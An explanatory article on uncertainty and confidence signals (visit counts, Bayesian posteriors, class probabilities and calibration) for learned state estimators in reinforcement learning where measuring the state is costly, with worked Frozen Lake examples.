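# Ensemble disagreement, class probabilities and visit counts as confidence signals for learned state estimators

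## What is a learned state estimator, and why does it need a confidence signal?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, a program that acts in an environment, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Most of its algorithms assume that the agent sees the state of the environment after every action, immediately and for free. That assumption fails in many applications. *Dynamic Observation Policies in Observation Cost-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Bellinger, Crowley and Tamblyn, 2023) lists materials design, deep-sea and planetary exploration, and medicine among the fields where finding out the state is expensive. *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a health app that can learn how its users feel only by sending them surveys, which they tire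 of.

An agent in that position can estimate the state instead of measuring it directly. A learned state estimator is a model trained from experience to do this. It outputs the current or next state, or a probability for each possible state. Estimates take few resources to produce but are sometimes wrong, so the agent also needs a confidence signal, which is a number for each estimate that indicates how far the agent can rely on it. With a good signal, the agent can act on the sound estimates, discount the doubtful ones and take a measurement where a mistake would have serious consequences.

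### States, measurements and beliefs

For example, in Frozen Lake, a standard test problem, an agent has to cross a grid of ice (8 by 8 squares in the larger version) from a start square to a goal square without falling through a hole. The state is the agent's current square, and the actions are left, right, up and down. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1, and everything else earns 0. An episode is one attempt, which ends at the goal or in a hole. In the version relevant here, the agent does not see its square unless it takes a measurement, which subtracts, say, 0.01 from its reward.

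If measuring carried no penalty, this would be a Markov decision process, a model in which the next state s' depends only on the current state s and the action a, with probability P(s'|s,a). *Act-Then-Measure* (Krale, Simão and Jansen, 2023) formally sets out the version with a penalty. In that version, a measurement reveals the true state completely and without noise, and an agent that doesn't measure receives no information about its new state.

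What the agent still has is a belief, a probability distribution b over the states it may be in. After an action without a measurement, it computes a new belief b' by the prediction step:

b'(s') = Σ b(s) P(s'|s,a), with the sum running over all states s.

In words, the probability of being in s' is the sum, over all earlier states, of the probability of having been in that state times the chance of moving from it to s'. Krale and colleagues also tested a "semi-slippery" lake, where the agent always moves in its chosen direction but half the time slides two squares instead of one. Suppose the agent knows it is on square 1 of a row and moves right. Its belief is now 0.5 on square 2 and 0.5 on square 3. If it moves right again without measuring, square 3 gets 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, square 4 gets 0.25 from each of the two earlier squares, or 0.5, and square 5 gets 0.25. A measurement now would put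 all the probability on one square.

The calculation needs P, which a learning agent does not know. The agent has to use an estimate instead, and any error in the estimate carries over into the belief.

### Dynamics models and perception models

An estimate of P is called a dynamics model. It is a state estimator that predicts the next state from the current state and the action. It learns from measured transitions and receives no new information about the world when the agent uses it. It typically predicts poorly for actions that the agent has rarely or never tried.

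A perception model infers the current state from sensor data such as an image. *Perception-Based Beliefs for POMDPs with Visual Observations* (Schäfers, Krale and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that has to decide whether to enter a junction. An image classifier takes the camera picture and returns a probability for each colour of the traffic light. It learns from pictures labelled with the correct colour, and it makes mistakes in fog, glare or other conditions missing from those pictures.

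An agent can combine the two kinds of estimator. In a full belief update, it first applies the prediction step and then reweights the result using its sensor readings. Schäfers and colleagues assumed the dynamics were known and trained only the perception model. The work that introduced the measure-or-estimate problem in its present form instead used a learned dynamics model and no sensor data between measurements.

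### Active measure reinforcement learning

That work is Bellinger, Coles and colleagues (2020), in *Active Measure Reinforcement Learning for Observation Cost Minimization*. At each step their agent picks an action pair (a, m). The first part is an ordinary action such as "move left", and the second says whether to measure the resulting state (m = 1) or estimate it (m = 0). A measurement costs C(1) = c, and an estimate costs nothing. The agent tries to maximise the costed return, the expected value of

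Σ γᵗ (R(sₜ, aₜ) − C(mₜ)),

where R is the reward and γ, set at 0.9 in the experiments, makes later rewards count for less. The reward always depends on the true state, whether or not the agent knows it.

Their algorithm, AMRL-Q, extends Q-learning, a classic method that keeps a table with one value Q for each action in each state. The value stands for the return the agent can expect if it takes that action and acts well afterwards. After each step the algorithm moves the entry a fraction α of the way towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best option in the next state. AMRL-Q gives every action two entries, one with measuring and one without, and subtracts the measurement cost from the reward:

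Q(s,(a,m)) ← Q(s,(a,m)) + α [r − C(m) + γ max Q(s',·) − Q(s,(a,m))].

The state estimator is a table of counts. Whenever the agent takes action a in state s and measures the result s', the entry for (s, a, s') goes up by one. When the agent chooses not to measure, it draws a next state at random in proportion to the counts and carries on as if it were there. It keeps no belief, so a draw from a fifty-fifty row and a draw from a certain row look alike one step later. (Krale and colleagues, who reimplemented the algorithm, describe it as taking the most likely next state rather than a random draw. On deterministic ice the two rules agree.)

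A chain of five states shows why the estimator can take over early. The agent starts at one end, moves left or right, and gets a reward at the other end. Moving at random, it visits the four states before the goal 8, 6, 4 and 2 times on average in the first episode, or about 4, 3, 2 and 1 tries of each action. If the moves are deterministic, one measured try of each action in each state is enough, so the count table is roughly complete after a single episode. Q-learning needs four episodes to propagate the reward back to the start, and an ordinary Q-learning agent measures the state at every step of those episodes.

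Bellinger and colleagues compared AMRL-Q with Q-learning and Dyna-Q, which both measure at every step. Dyna-Q speeds up Q-learning by also training on experience simulated by a learned model. On a deterministic Chain of 11 states, with a measurement cost of 0.05, all three learned equally short routes, and AMRL-Q replaced all its measurements with estimates in fewer than 30 episodes. On the deterministic 8 × 8 Frozen Lake and on Taxi, where the agent drives around a grid to pick up and drop off a passenger, the averages per episode were as follows.

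| | Frozen Lake, steps | Frozen Lake, measurements | Taxi, steps | Taxi, measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 13.99 | 13.99 | 14.83 | 14.83 |
| Dyna-Q | 15.45 | 15.45 | 14.67 | 14.67 |
| AMRL-Q | 18.52 | 10.50 | 15.30 | 12.13 |

On the lake, AMRL-Q made a quarter fewer measurements than Q-learning but took about a third more steps. It was still measuring after more than half of its steps, although an agent that knows its starting square on deterministic ice eventually needs no measurements. In Taxi, where the penalty is 0.01 per measurement and 1 per step, saving 2.7 measurements raised the return by 0.027, while the extra half step lowered it by nearly 0.5. The experiments show that an agent can learn a policy and a state estimator together and shift from measuring to using the estimator, but they are weaker evidence that it shifts at the right moment.

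When the agent switches from measuring to estimating depends on a number that the experimenter sets by hand. Before training, AMRL-Q sets every "measure" entry in the value table to a small positive number, typically 0.1, and every "estimate" entry to zero. The agent prefers the higher entry, so at first it measures. Each measured try then lowers the "measure" entry towards its true value, which includes the measurement cost, until the "estimate" entry is higher. For an action that drops the agent into a hole, with no reward, a measurement cost of 0.01 and α = 0.1, the "measure" entry falls below zero after 23 tries if it started at 0.1, and after 66 if it started at 10. On deterministic ice, the count table was already correct after one try.

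So the switch depends on the head start, the learning rate and the cost, not on whether the estimator has become accurate. Bellinger and colleagues saw the consequences when they made the environments random. On a Chain whose two actions sometimes swap, a head start of 0.005 led the agent to use its estimator too soon, so it lost track of its position and took more steps and more measurements than with 0.01. On the slippery Frozen Lake, they had to raise the head start to 10.0, ten times the largest reward in the game, and the agent began to move away from measuring only after about 1,000 episodes. Krale and colleagues later found that AMRL-Q always ends up not measuring, even in random environments where measuring is worthwhile.

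The count table already records how many measurements are behind each estimate, but AMRL-Q doesn't use that number when deciding whether to measure. Bellinger and colleagues expected a method that used the model's confidence to do better, and left it to future work.

In *Balancing Information with Observation Costs in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bellinger, Drozdyuk and colleagues (2021) dropped the learned estimator they had used before. When the agent declined to measure, it received the last measured state again, with a flag marking it as stale. With this setup, standard deep reinforcement learning algorithms managed with up to 50% fewer measurements. On Cartpole, a pole-balancing task, the agent ended up measuring at every second step, however large the penalty for measuring, because without a memory or a model it could not go more than one step without a measurement. Longer gaps require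 a way to estimate what has happened since the last measurement, and therefore a way to tell when that estimate has become unreliable.

### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

An estimate can be doubtful for two reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data or knowledge and, unlike aleatoric uncertainty, can be removed with more data. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, compare a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili may give even odds in both cases, but a dictionary would remove only the doubt about the word. They also quote the example of a weather forecaster who is very certain that the chance of rain is 50%, but on another day has too little data to be sure of an estimate of 20%.

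The distinction matters to an agent that can gather more information, though Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that it may not matter to someone who has to decide immediately. Gao and colleagues separate two benefits of a measurement. It helps the agent learn how the environment works, and it helps the agent identify its current state before the next action. The first benefit shrinks as epistemic uncertainty falls, but the second remains even when the agent knows the environment perfectly, because random transitions keep making it uncertain about its state.

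The textbook definitions are disputed. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, collected seven schools of thought whose definitions conflict. For example, suppose a learner has narrowed its explanations down to two, one under which an event is certain and one under which it is impossible. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum if it means disagreement between the remaining explanations, but close to zero if it means the number of explanations left.

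Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, objects to the phrase "more data". In Young's example, every training point comes from one region, where the labels are fair coin flips, but the question concerns a second region, where a hidden bit fixes the label. No amount of data from the first region gives any information about the bit, while one observation from the second reveals it. An agent on the ice has the same problem if it measures one action a thousand times and then has to predict the result of another it has never tried. For state estimators, then, only data that bears on the action and state in question removes epistemic uncertainty.

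Learning does not always make a model less uncertain. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) points out that a model fitted to a few examples may be overconfident. More data then raises its stated uncertainty while bringing it closer to the truth. A falling uncertainty score is therefore weak evidence that an estimator has improved.

### Calibration

A confidence signal expressed as a probability can be checked against what happens. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a calibrated model that makes 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8 each, about 80 of which should be correct. Formally, for every p between 0 and 1, a prediction with stated confidence p should have probability p of being correct.

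That condition covers only the most probable answer. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) distinguishes it from a stricter one, which covers the probability of every class. Under the stricter condition, 30% of all the inputs to which a model gives a 0.3 probability of class y should belong to y. This condition is the relevant one for an agent that keeps a belief, because the prediction step uses all the probabilities.

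To test calibration on a finite sample, one sorts the predictions into bins by stated confidence and works out, for each bin, the average confidence and the share of correct predictions. A reliability diagram plots the second against the first. For a perfectly calibrated model the points lie on the diagonal, and for an overconfident one they lie below it. Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, with each bin weighted by its share of the predictions:

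ECE = Σ (nₘ / n) × |accuracy in bin m − average confidence in bin m|,

where nₘ is the number of predictions in bin m and n is the total. Suppose a state estimator has made 100 estimates.

| Stated confidence | Estimates | Correct | Observed accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 50 | 30 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| 0.80 | 30 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 15 | 0.75 | 0.20 |

The error is 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.07. The estimator is overconfident by seven percentage points on average, and the gap is largest where it is most confident. Calibration diagrams and binned error measures are still the usual tools. *VOLTA* (2026) lists refinements such as diagrams with error bars and an error measure that needs no bins.

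A low expected calibration error doesn't mean that the agent knows where it is. If the agent slides on ice half of the time, an estimator that gives even odds of sliding is perfectly calibrated, but the agent still can't tell whether it slid. Averaging can also hide the estimates that most need a warning. Suppose that 990 of 1,000 estimates concern familiar actions and show no gap between confidence and accuracy. The other 10 concern actions the agent has hardly tried. They sit in their own bin with a stated confidence of 1.0, and half of them are wrong. The expected calibration error is still only 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. Hüllermeier and Waegeman make the same point about medicine, where a patient wants to know how reliable a test is in her own case, not on average.

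### Three cases with two outcomes

Three spots on the semi-slippery lake illustrate these ideas with an example small enough to work out by hand. At each spot, the agent considers one action, which either moves it one square or makes it slide two. The agent has measured the following results from its earlier tries.

| Case | Measured tries | Moved one square | Slid two squares |
|---|---|---|---|
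| A | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In case A the agent knows the ice about as well as anyone could but still cannot predict where the next move will end, so nearly all of its uncertainty is aleatoric. In case B it has seen only two outcomes, and they were identical. Ice that led to either of two outcomes with equal probability would also produce a matching pair half of the time, so the ice may be safe or as random as in case A. In case C the agent has no observations, so it cannot tell how random the ice is.

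An agent cannot tell the three cases apart from its estimates alone. Raw frequencies from a count table give even odds in case A. In case B, they predict a single square with certainty after just two tries. In case C, they give no estimate. If the agent then treats both outcomes as equally likely, it gets the same even odds that 200 measurements support in case A.

Researchers have proposed three signals that might do better. The visit count is the number of times the agent has measured the outcome of a given action in a given state. Class probabilities are the numbers, summing to one, that a classifier assigns to the possible states. Ensemble disagreement is the spread among the predictions of several models trained for the same task, such as neural networks that started from different random weights.

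## How do visit counts measure uncertainty?

An agent can estimate P(s'|s,a) by dividing the count for that outcome, n(s,a,s'), by the visit count, n(s,a). The division discards the total, so one slide in 2 tries and 100 slides in 200 tries give the same estimate. Dearden, Friedman and Andre (1999), in *Model based Bayesian Exploration*, criticised virtually all the model-based reinforcement learning of their time for relying on such point estimates. They showed that an agent can track its uncertainty using essentially the same resources, because it needs only the counts it already stores.

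### The posterior distribution

The method is Bayesian. The agent starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible values of the unknown transition probabilities. Each measurement turns the prior into a posterior, which gives more weight to the values that made the result likely.

Take one action in one state, with k possible next states whose true probabilities are p₁, …, pₖ. The usual prior is a Dirichlet distribution, whose density is proportional to

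p₁^(α₁ − 1) × … × pₖ^(αₖ − 1),

where the α's are positive numbers that the designer chooses. If the agent has measured next state i on nᵢ occasions, the probability of its results is proportional to p₁^n₁ × … × pₖ^nₖ. Bayes' rule multiplies the two expressions, so the exponents add up:

posterior ∝ p₁^(α₁ + n₁ − 1) × … × pₖ^(αₖ + nₖ − 1).

The posterior is another Dirichlet distribution, with each α increased by the matching count. Each new measurement adds 1 to one of these parameters, and the original α's act like counts of imaginary measurements made before the real ones.

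Write φᵢ for αᵢ + nᵢ and φ₀ for the sum of all the φ's. The integral of the product over all possible probabilities has a known value, and raising φᵢ by 1 multiplies that value by φᵢ/φ₀. Multiplying the density by pᵢ raises exactly that exponent, so φᵢ/φ₀ is the mean of pᵢ. Repeating the step gives the mean of pᵢ², which is φᵢ(φᵢ + 1) / (φ₀(φ₀ + 1)). Subtracting the square of the mean leaves the variance:

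mean mᵢ = φᵢ / φ₀, variance = mᵢ(1 − mᵢ) / (φ₀ + 1).

The mean is the agent's prediction for the next try. The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, estimates how far the true probability is likely to be from it. Because φ₀ grows by 1 with every measurement, the standard deviation shrinks roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of measurements.

With two outcomes, the Dirichlet distribution is called a Beta distribution. Under the uniform prior, Beta(1,1), every probability between 0 and 1 is equally plausible. This prior gives the following results for the three spots on the semi-slippery lake, where p is the probability of moving one square rather than sliding two.

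| Case | Measured results | Posterior | Mean of p | Standard deviation | Central 95% of the posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 single moves, 100 slides | Beta(101, 101) | 0.50 | 0.035 | 0.43 to 0.57 |
| B | 2 single moves | Beta(3, 1) | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.29 to 0.99 |
| C | none | Beta(1, 1) | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.025 to 0.975 |

Cases A and C have the same mean, but their standard deviations differ by a factor of eight. In case B, the raw frequencies gave a single move a probability of 1. The posterior gives that move a probability of 0.75, with a one in eight chance that the ice makes the agent slide more often than not.

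The prior has a large influence when there are many possible next states. Suppose the agent starts with a uniform prior over all 64 squares of the lake, although its action can lead to only two of them. After two identical results, it gives the observed square a probability of only 3/66, or less than 5%. Even after the 200 tries of case A, it still gives 62/264, nearly a quarter of the probability, to squares it has never reached from there. Dearden and colleagues noted this weakness and recommended a sparse prior, which puts most of the probability on outcomes already seen and leaves a little for new ones.

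### A bound without a prior

A frequentist bound limits the distance between the observed frequencies and the true probabilities, whatever the true probabilities are. The standard one for transition tables comes from a 2003 report by Weissman and colleagues. As Qian, Fruit and colleagues (2020), in *Concentration Inequalities for Multinoulli Random Variables*, restate it, the following holds with a probability of at least 1 − δ:

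‖p̂ − p‖₁ ≤ √( 2 ln((2^S − 2)/δ) / n ).

Here p̂ is the observed frequencies, p is the true probabilities, S is the number of possible next states and n is the number of measured tries. The left side is the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences between p̂ and p over all next states. As Berend and Kontorovich (2012) point out in *On the Convergence of the Empirical Distribution*, this distance is twice the largest difference between the probabilities that p̂ and p give to the same event, so it cannot exceed 2.

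For two outcomes and 95% confidence, the expression under the root is 2 ln(40)/n, or 7.38/n. In case A the bound is 0.19, so each observed frequency is within 0.096 of the true probability. In case B the bound is 1.92, and the largest possible value is 2, so the agent can conclude only that the action moves it one square at least 4% of the time. In case C, n is zero, so the bound doesn't rule out any probabilities.

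The bound is loose for small samples. In case B, an exact 95% interval starts at 0.16 instead of 0.04, because two single moves in a row would have a probability of less than 2.5% if p were below 0.16.

The error bound also widens with the number of possible next states. With 64 states, the agent needs about 2,570 tries to get the same bound that 200 tries give with two states. Qian and colleagues argued that a 2017 lemma that removed this dependence may not be correct, because the error grows with the square root of the number of states when all outcomes are equally likely. The error is smaller when few outcomes are possible. Berend and Kontorovich proved that the average L1 distance is at most the sum of the square roots of the true probabilities, divided by the square root of the number of tries. For an action that leads to two of the 64 states with equal probability, this limit is 0.10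 after 200 tries. But an agent can't calculate it without knowing the true probabilities.

### Known states and exploration bonuses

Two classic algorithms use counts to decide where an agent should gather experience. *R-max* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) labels every action in every state "known" or "unknown". All actions start as unknown, and in the agent's model an unknown action leads to an imaginary state that gives the maximum reward forever. Once the agent has recorded enough outcomes of an action, it replaces this assumption with the observed frequencies and labels the action known. The agent always follows the best plan under its current model. The proof that R-max learns in polynomial time relies on the fact that this plan either earns a nearly optimal reward or has a good chance of trying an unknown action.

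The threshold in the proof is at least (4NTR/ε)³, where N is the number of states, T the planning horizon, R the largest reward and ε the tolerated error. With 64 states, a horizon of 100 steps, a largest reward of 1 and an error of 0.1, the threshold is at least 256,000³, or about 1.7 × 10¹⁶ tries of each action, which is too many to be practical. In *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes*, Strehl and Littman (2008) tested R-Max on two small problems, and the best thresholds they found were 16 and 6.

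A threshold also treats the second try and the fifteenth alike. Model-based interval estimation (MBIE), the subject of Strehl and Littman's paper, uses the count at every stage. It plans with the most favourable transition probabilities that the L1 bound allows. To find them, it moves probability equal to half the bound's width from the worst next states to the best one. If the better square in case A is the one two steps away, MBIE raises its probability from 0.50 to 0.596. In case B, it raises the same square's probability from 0 to 0.96, because two tries rule out so little.

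Strehl and Littman also analysed a simpler version that plans with the observed frequencies and adds a bonus of β/√n(s,a) to the value of each action. With β = 1, the bonus is 0.71 after 2 tries and 0.07 after 200. An untried action gets the highest possible value. With either version, the agent is guaranteed, with high probability, to act nearly optimally on all but a polynomial number of steps.

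They compared the algorithms over the first 5,000 steps of two problems. In RiverSwim, which has six states, the agent must swim against a current to reach a large reward, and all the algorithms found it. In SixArms, which has seven states, both versions of MBIE quickly ruled out the poor actions. R-Max settled on a poor policy when its threshold was low and wasted many tries when it was high. Rao and Whiteson, who proposed a rival algorithm called V-MAX, also observed that R-Max performs poorly in practice and that MBIE needs careful tuning.

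For 95% confidence with seven states, the L1 bound is 3.96/√n. The best tuned setting on SixArms was 0.08/√n, about fifty times narrower, and on RiverSwim the best width for the transition interval was zero. In practice, tuning keeps the 1/√n shape, so the bonus still ranks actions by how little the agent has tried them, but its size no longer corresponds to any stated level of confidence.

R-Max and MBIE make little-tried actions more attractive, which helps an agent learn. An agent that has to rely on an estimate may need the opposite. *Evolving Robustness-Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* (Song, Wang and Zhou, 2026) obtains both behaviours from the same Dirichlet posterior by valuing each action at a chosen quantile of it. If moving one square is worth 1 and sliding two squares, into a hole, is worth 0, the value of the action is p.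 At the 10% quantile, the action is worth 0.46 in cases A and B and 0.10 in case C. At the 90% quantile, it is worth 0.54 in case A, 0.97 in case B and 0.90 in case C. An agent using the 10% quantile therefore values the action with two lucky tries in case B no more than the well-tested action in case A, while an agent using the 90% quantile strongly prefers the action in case B. Song and colleagues proved that the average distortion from choosing a quantile shrinks as 1/√N, where N is the amount of data. Their algorithm starts with low quantiles and raises them as data accumulate, especially for actions with few visits.

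An agent can also use a visit-count threshold to decide whether to measure, as in Dyna-ATMQ, an algorithm by Krale and colleagues.

### What the guarantees assume

The L1 bound requires independent samples. Strehl and Littman gave a three-state example in which an agent's samples are not independent. State 1 always leads to state 2, state 2 leads to state 1 or state 3 with equal probability, and state 3 leads only to itself. An agent can try state 2 for the twentieth time only if the first 19 tries all took it back to state 1. After the twentieth try, it therefore estimates the probability of returning to state 1 as either 1 or 0.95. The true value is 0.5, and the error of either estimate exceeds the 95% bound for 20 tries.

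The guarantee still holds because such a run has a probability of only 1 in 524,288. Strehl and Littman proved in general that an agent is no more likely to see a given sequence of outcomes than someone drawing them independently. The 95% therefore describes the method as a whole, not every agent that has reached a count of 20. This is less of a problem in Frozen Lake, because the agent returns to the start after every fall and can try the same square again.

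The dynamics must also stay the same. Suppose the ice in case A changes after the 200 tries, so that the agent always moves one square. After 50 more tries, the posterior mean is 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.031, so the true value, 1, is thirteen standard deviations away. The signal indicates more confidence than before, although the estimate is badly wrong. MBIE, in the form that Strehl and Littman analysed, would never detect the change, because it ignores all outcomes of an action after a fixed number of tries.

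Finally, the agent has to know which state it is in. Brafman and Tennenholtz list this among their central assumptions, and MBIE relies on it too. An agent that skips measurements can easily violate it. If it guesses that it is on square 12, moves right and then measures, it may credit the result to square 12 when it started from square 13. The count and apparent confidence for square 12 then rise because of data from square 13. The safe rule is to record a transition only when the agent has measured both ends of it, so an agent that seldom measures also learns slowly.

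### Why the count is not enough

A high count means the agent's estimates of the transition probabilities are accurate, but the next state may still be hard to predict. In case A, the agent's best guess is still wrong half the time. If all 200 tries had moved it one square, the count would be the same, but the guess would almost always be right.

The posterior separates aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. If a single move counts as 1 and a slide as 0, the variance of the next outcome is m(1 − m), where p is the probability of a single move and m is its posterior mean. This variance is the sum of the posterior average of p(1 − p), which is aleatoric, and the posterior variance of p, which is epistemic.

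| Measured results | Total variance | Aleatoric part | Epistemic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 100 single moves, 100 slides | 0.250 | 0.249 | 0.001 |
| B: 2 single moves | 0.188 | 0.150 | 0.038 |
| C: none | 0.250 | 0.167 | 0.083 |
| 200 single moves | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.00002 |

An agent therefore has to read the count together with the frequencies. In case A, the agent can measure after the move to find out where it is, but it learns almost nothing about the ice, whereas in case C it learns both. The aleatoric column is less reliable when counts are low. In case C, the 0.167 comes entirely from the uniform prior because the agent has no observations of this ice.

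### Where tables fail

A table has a separate row for each action in each state, and what an agent learns about one row doesn't change its estimates for the others. Dearden and colleagues stated this assumption explicitly. The 8 × 8 lake has 64 squares and four actions, so its table has 256 rows. An agent that has thoroughly explored 255 of them still has the uniform prior for the last one, even if the ice is the same everywhere. Trying every row 200 times, as in case A, would take 51,200 measured steps.

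This is tolerable on a small grid but not for images. An image of just 64 black-and-white pixels has 2⁶⁴, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, possible forms. A camera image has far more, and a slight change in the light is enough to produce one that the agent has never seen. Almost every count is then zero, so the counts can't distinguish between most states. Continuous quantities such as position or speed cause the same problem, because an exact value hardly ever recurs.

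One remedy is to divide the state space into cells and count visits to each cell. *Interval Estimation for Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms in Continuous-State Domains* (White and White, 2010) describes earlier work that did this and marked a cell as known once its count passed a threshold. Cell size is hard to choose. Dividing each of a robot arm's six joint angles into ten intervals already makes a million cells, most of which stay empty. Larger cells collect visits faster but pool states that behave differently, so a high count may come mostly from states unlike the current one.

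Replacing the table with a function that generalises between states removes the empty rows, which can hide the fact that a state is new. White and White estimated confidence intervals for such functions from how much a prediction had varied during learning. They found that the method fails when the current state activates only features the agent has never encountered. Learning has not yet changed the weights for those features, so all the past predictions are identical and the variance appears low. A visit count of zero would have shown that the state was new. Later researchers have trained neural networks to supply a pseudo-count, which is meant to identify unfamiliar states even where states rarely repeat.

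## What do a classifier's output probabilities say about its confidence?

A classifier that predicts the next state gives a probability for each possible state, which can serve as a confidence signal without extra computation. Unlike a count table, a neural network also produces an output for states that the agent has never visited. How reliable these probabilities are depends on how training shapes them and how closely the current input resembles the training data.

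### Softmax and log loss

A neural network classifier first computes one number for each class, its logit, which can be any real number. The softmax function turns the logits z₁, …, z_K into probabilities:

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)).

Softmax exponentiates each logit, which makes every value positive, then divides by the sum of the exponentials so that the values add up to one. The resulting probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. With two classes, the first probability is 1/(1 + e^(−g)), where g = z₁ − z₂ is the difference between the two logits, so logits of (4, 0) give probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02.

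Training adjusts the network to reduce its log loss, also known as cross-entropy. The log loss for a single example is −ln q, where q is the probability the network gave the correct class. With logits of (4, 0), the loss is 0.02 if the first class is correct and 4.0 if the second is.

This loss rewards honest probabilities. Suppose the true probabilities of the classes, given the input, are p₁, …, p_K and the classifier outputs q₁, …, q_K. Its expected log loss is −Σ pᵢ ln qᵢ. Outputting the true probabilities instead would give −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ. The difference is

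−Σ pᵢ ln(qᵢ/pᵢ) ≥ −Σ pᵢ (qᵢ/pᵢ − 1) = 1 − Σ qᵢ ≥ 0,

where the sums run over the classes with pᵢ above zero. The first step uses the fact that ln x is never greater than x − 1 and equals it only at x = 1. The expected loss is therefore lowest when every qᵢ equals pᵢ, and nowhere else.

### What the probabilities leave out

A real classifier minimises its average loss on a finite set of examples, not the expected loss. Take a tabular classifier, which has a separate pair of logits for each action in each state. If k of the n measured tries moved the agent one square, the average loss for that row is

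−(k/n) ln q − (1 − k/n) ln(1 − q),

where q is the probability of a single move. This is the same expression as before, with the observed frequency in place of the true probability, so the minimum is at q = k/n. The optimum is the raw frequency from a count table, and the number of tries is lost in the same way.

On the semi-slippery lake, the classifier's optimal output for a single move is therefore 0.5 in case A and 1.0 in case B, which has only two tries. Case C has no examples, so training never changes the logits. If they start out equal, the output is 0.5, the same as in case A.

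Softmax can't output exactly 1 from finite logits, so in case B the gap between the logits keeps growing as long as training continues. Suppose gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a parameter in the direction that lowers the loss, starts from a gap of zero with a learning rate of 1. The probability of a single move reaches about 0.99 after 100 steps and 0.999 after 1,000. The agent has still seen only two tries, so the extra confidence comes entirely from longer training.

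A neural network has no separate rows, so its output for an untried action depends on what it has learned elsewhere. If the neighbouring squares never make the agent slide, the network may give a single move a probability of 0.99 in case C too. This prediction may well be right, but its probability looks the same as a 0.99 based on hundreds of tries. Class probabilities can therefore describe aleatoric uncertainty well without showing a lack of data.

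### Highest probability, margin and entropy

An agent that wants a single confidence score usually computes one of three from the class probabilities.

- The highest probability is max qᵢ. Much of the literature calls it the maximum softmax probability.
- The margin is the highest probability minus the second highest.
- The entropy is −Σ qᵢ ln qᵢ. It is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, ln K, when all K classes are equally likely, so a low entropy means high confidence.

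With two classes, the three scores always rank estimates in the same order, because the margin rises and the entropy falls as the highest probability rises. With more classes, the rankings can differ. Kuboyama (2026), in *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?*, gives an example with the probabilities (0.60, 0.39, 0.01) for one image and (0.55, 0.23, 0.22) for another. The first image has the higher top probability and the lower entropy (0.72 against 1.00), so it ranks as more confident on both scores, but its strong runner-up gives it a smaller margin than the second image (0.21 against 0.32).

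For an agent on the ice, these could be two beliefs about which of three squares it is on. If the probabilities are right, the highest one is the chance that the agent's best guess is correct. The margin is the gap between the two highest probabilities, and the entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are across all three squares.

The best score depends on the model and the data. Kuboyama compared the three on two image classifiers and two data sets, accepting the most confident predictions first and penalising early mistakes most. Each score did best in at least one case. Identifying exactly which score was best took between 68% and 91% of the 10,000 labels in each test set, which would rarely be worthwhile for an agent that has to obtain its own labels. None of the three scores can recover the number of tries, because they are calculated from probabilities that no longer contain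 it.

### Overconfident and underconfident networks

The proof that minimizing log loss gives calibrated probabilities holds only for a model that can represent the true probabilities and has unlimited data. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* attributes the miscalibration of real networks to model mismatch and overfitting.

Overfitting can make a classifier overconfident. Once a large network classifies every training example correctly, further training can still lower the loss by enlarging the gaps between the network's logits. This leaves its predictions unchanged but raises its confidence, including its confidence in wrong predictions on new data. In 2017, Guo and colleagues observed this in a 110-layer network trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Late in training, the network's probability estimates for test images got worse, as measured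 by log loss, even though its error rate fell from 29% to 27%.

Their 110-layer network had an expected calibration error of 16.5%, compared with 4.9% for LeNet, a much older design with five layers. LeNet was less accurate, but its average confidence was close to its accuracy. Calibration errors were larger in deeper and wider networks, and in those trained with batch normalisation (a technique that stabilises training) or weaker weight decay (a penalty on large weights). But overfitting may not be the whole explanation. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) cites theoretical results on logistic regression in which calibration does not steadily worsen as the number of parameters grows.

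The finding that modern networks are overconfident did not hold for the next generation. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* compared 180 image classifiers from 16 families in 2021. Two of the newer families, vision transformers and MLP-Mixers, were accurate and well calibrated. Within most families, larger models were slightly worse calibrated on familiar data but better calibrated on shifted data, such as blurred or redrawn images. Changing the amount of pretraining data by a factor of about 300 had no consistent effect on calibration.

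More recent architectures can be underconfident instead. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) tested three of them, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes, and found all three underconfident. ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time with a calibration error of 9.4%, while an older vision transformer was right 81.8% of the time with an error of 3.8%. On four sets of medical images, however, convolutional networks were better calibrated than transformers, regardless of generation.

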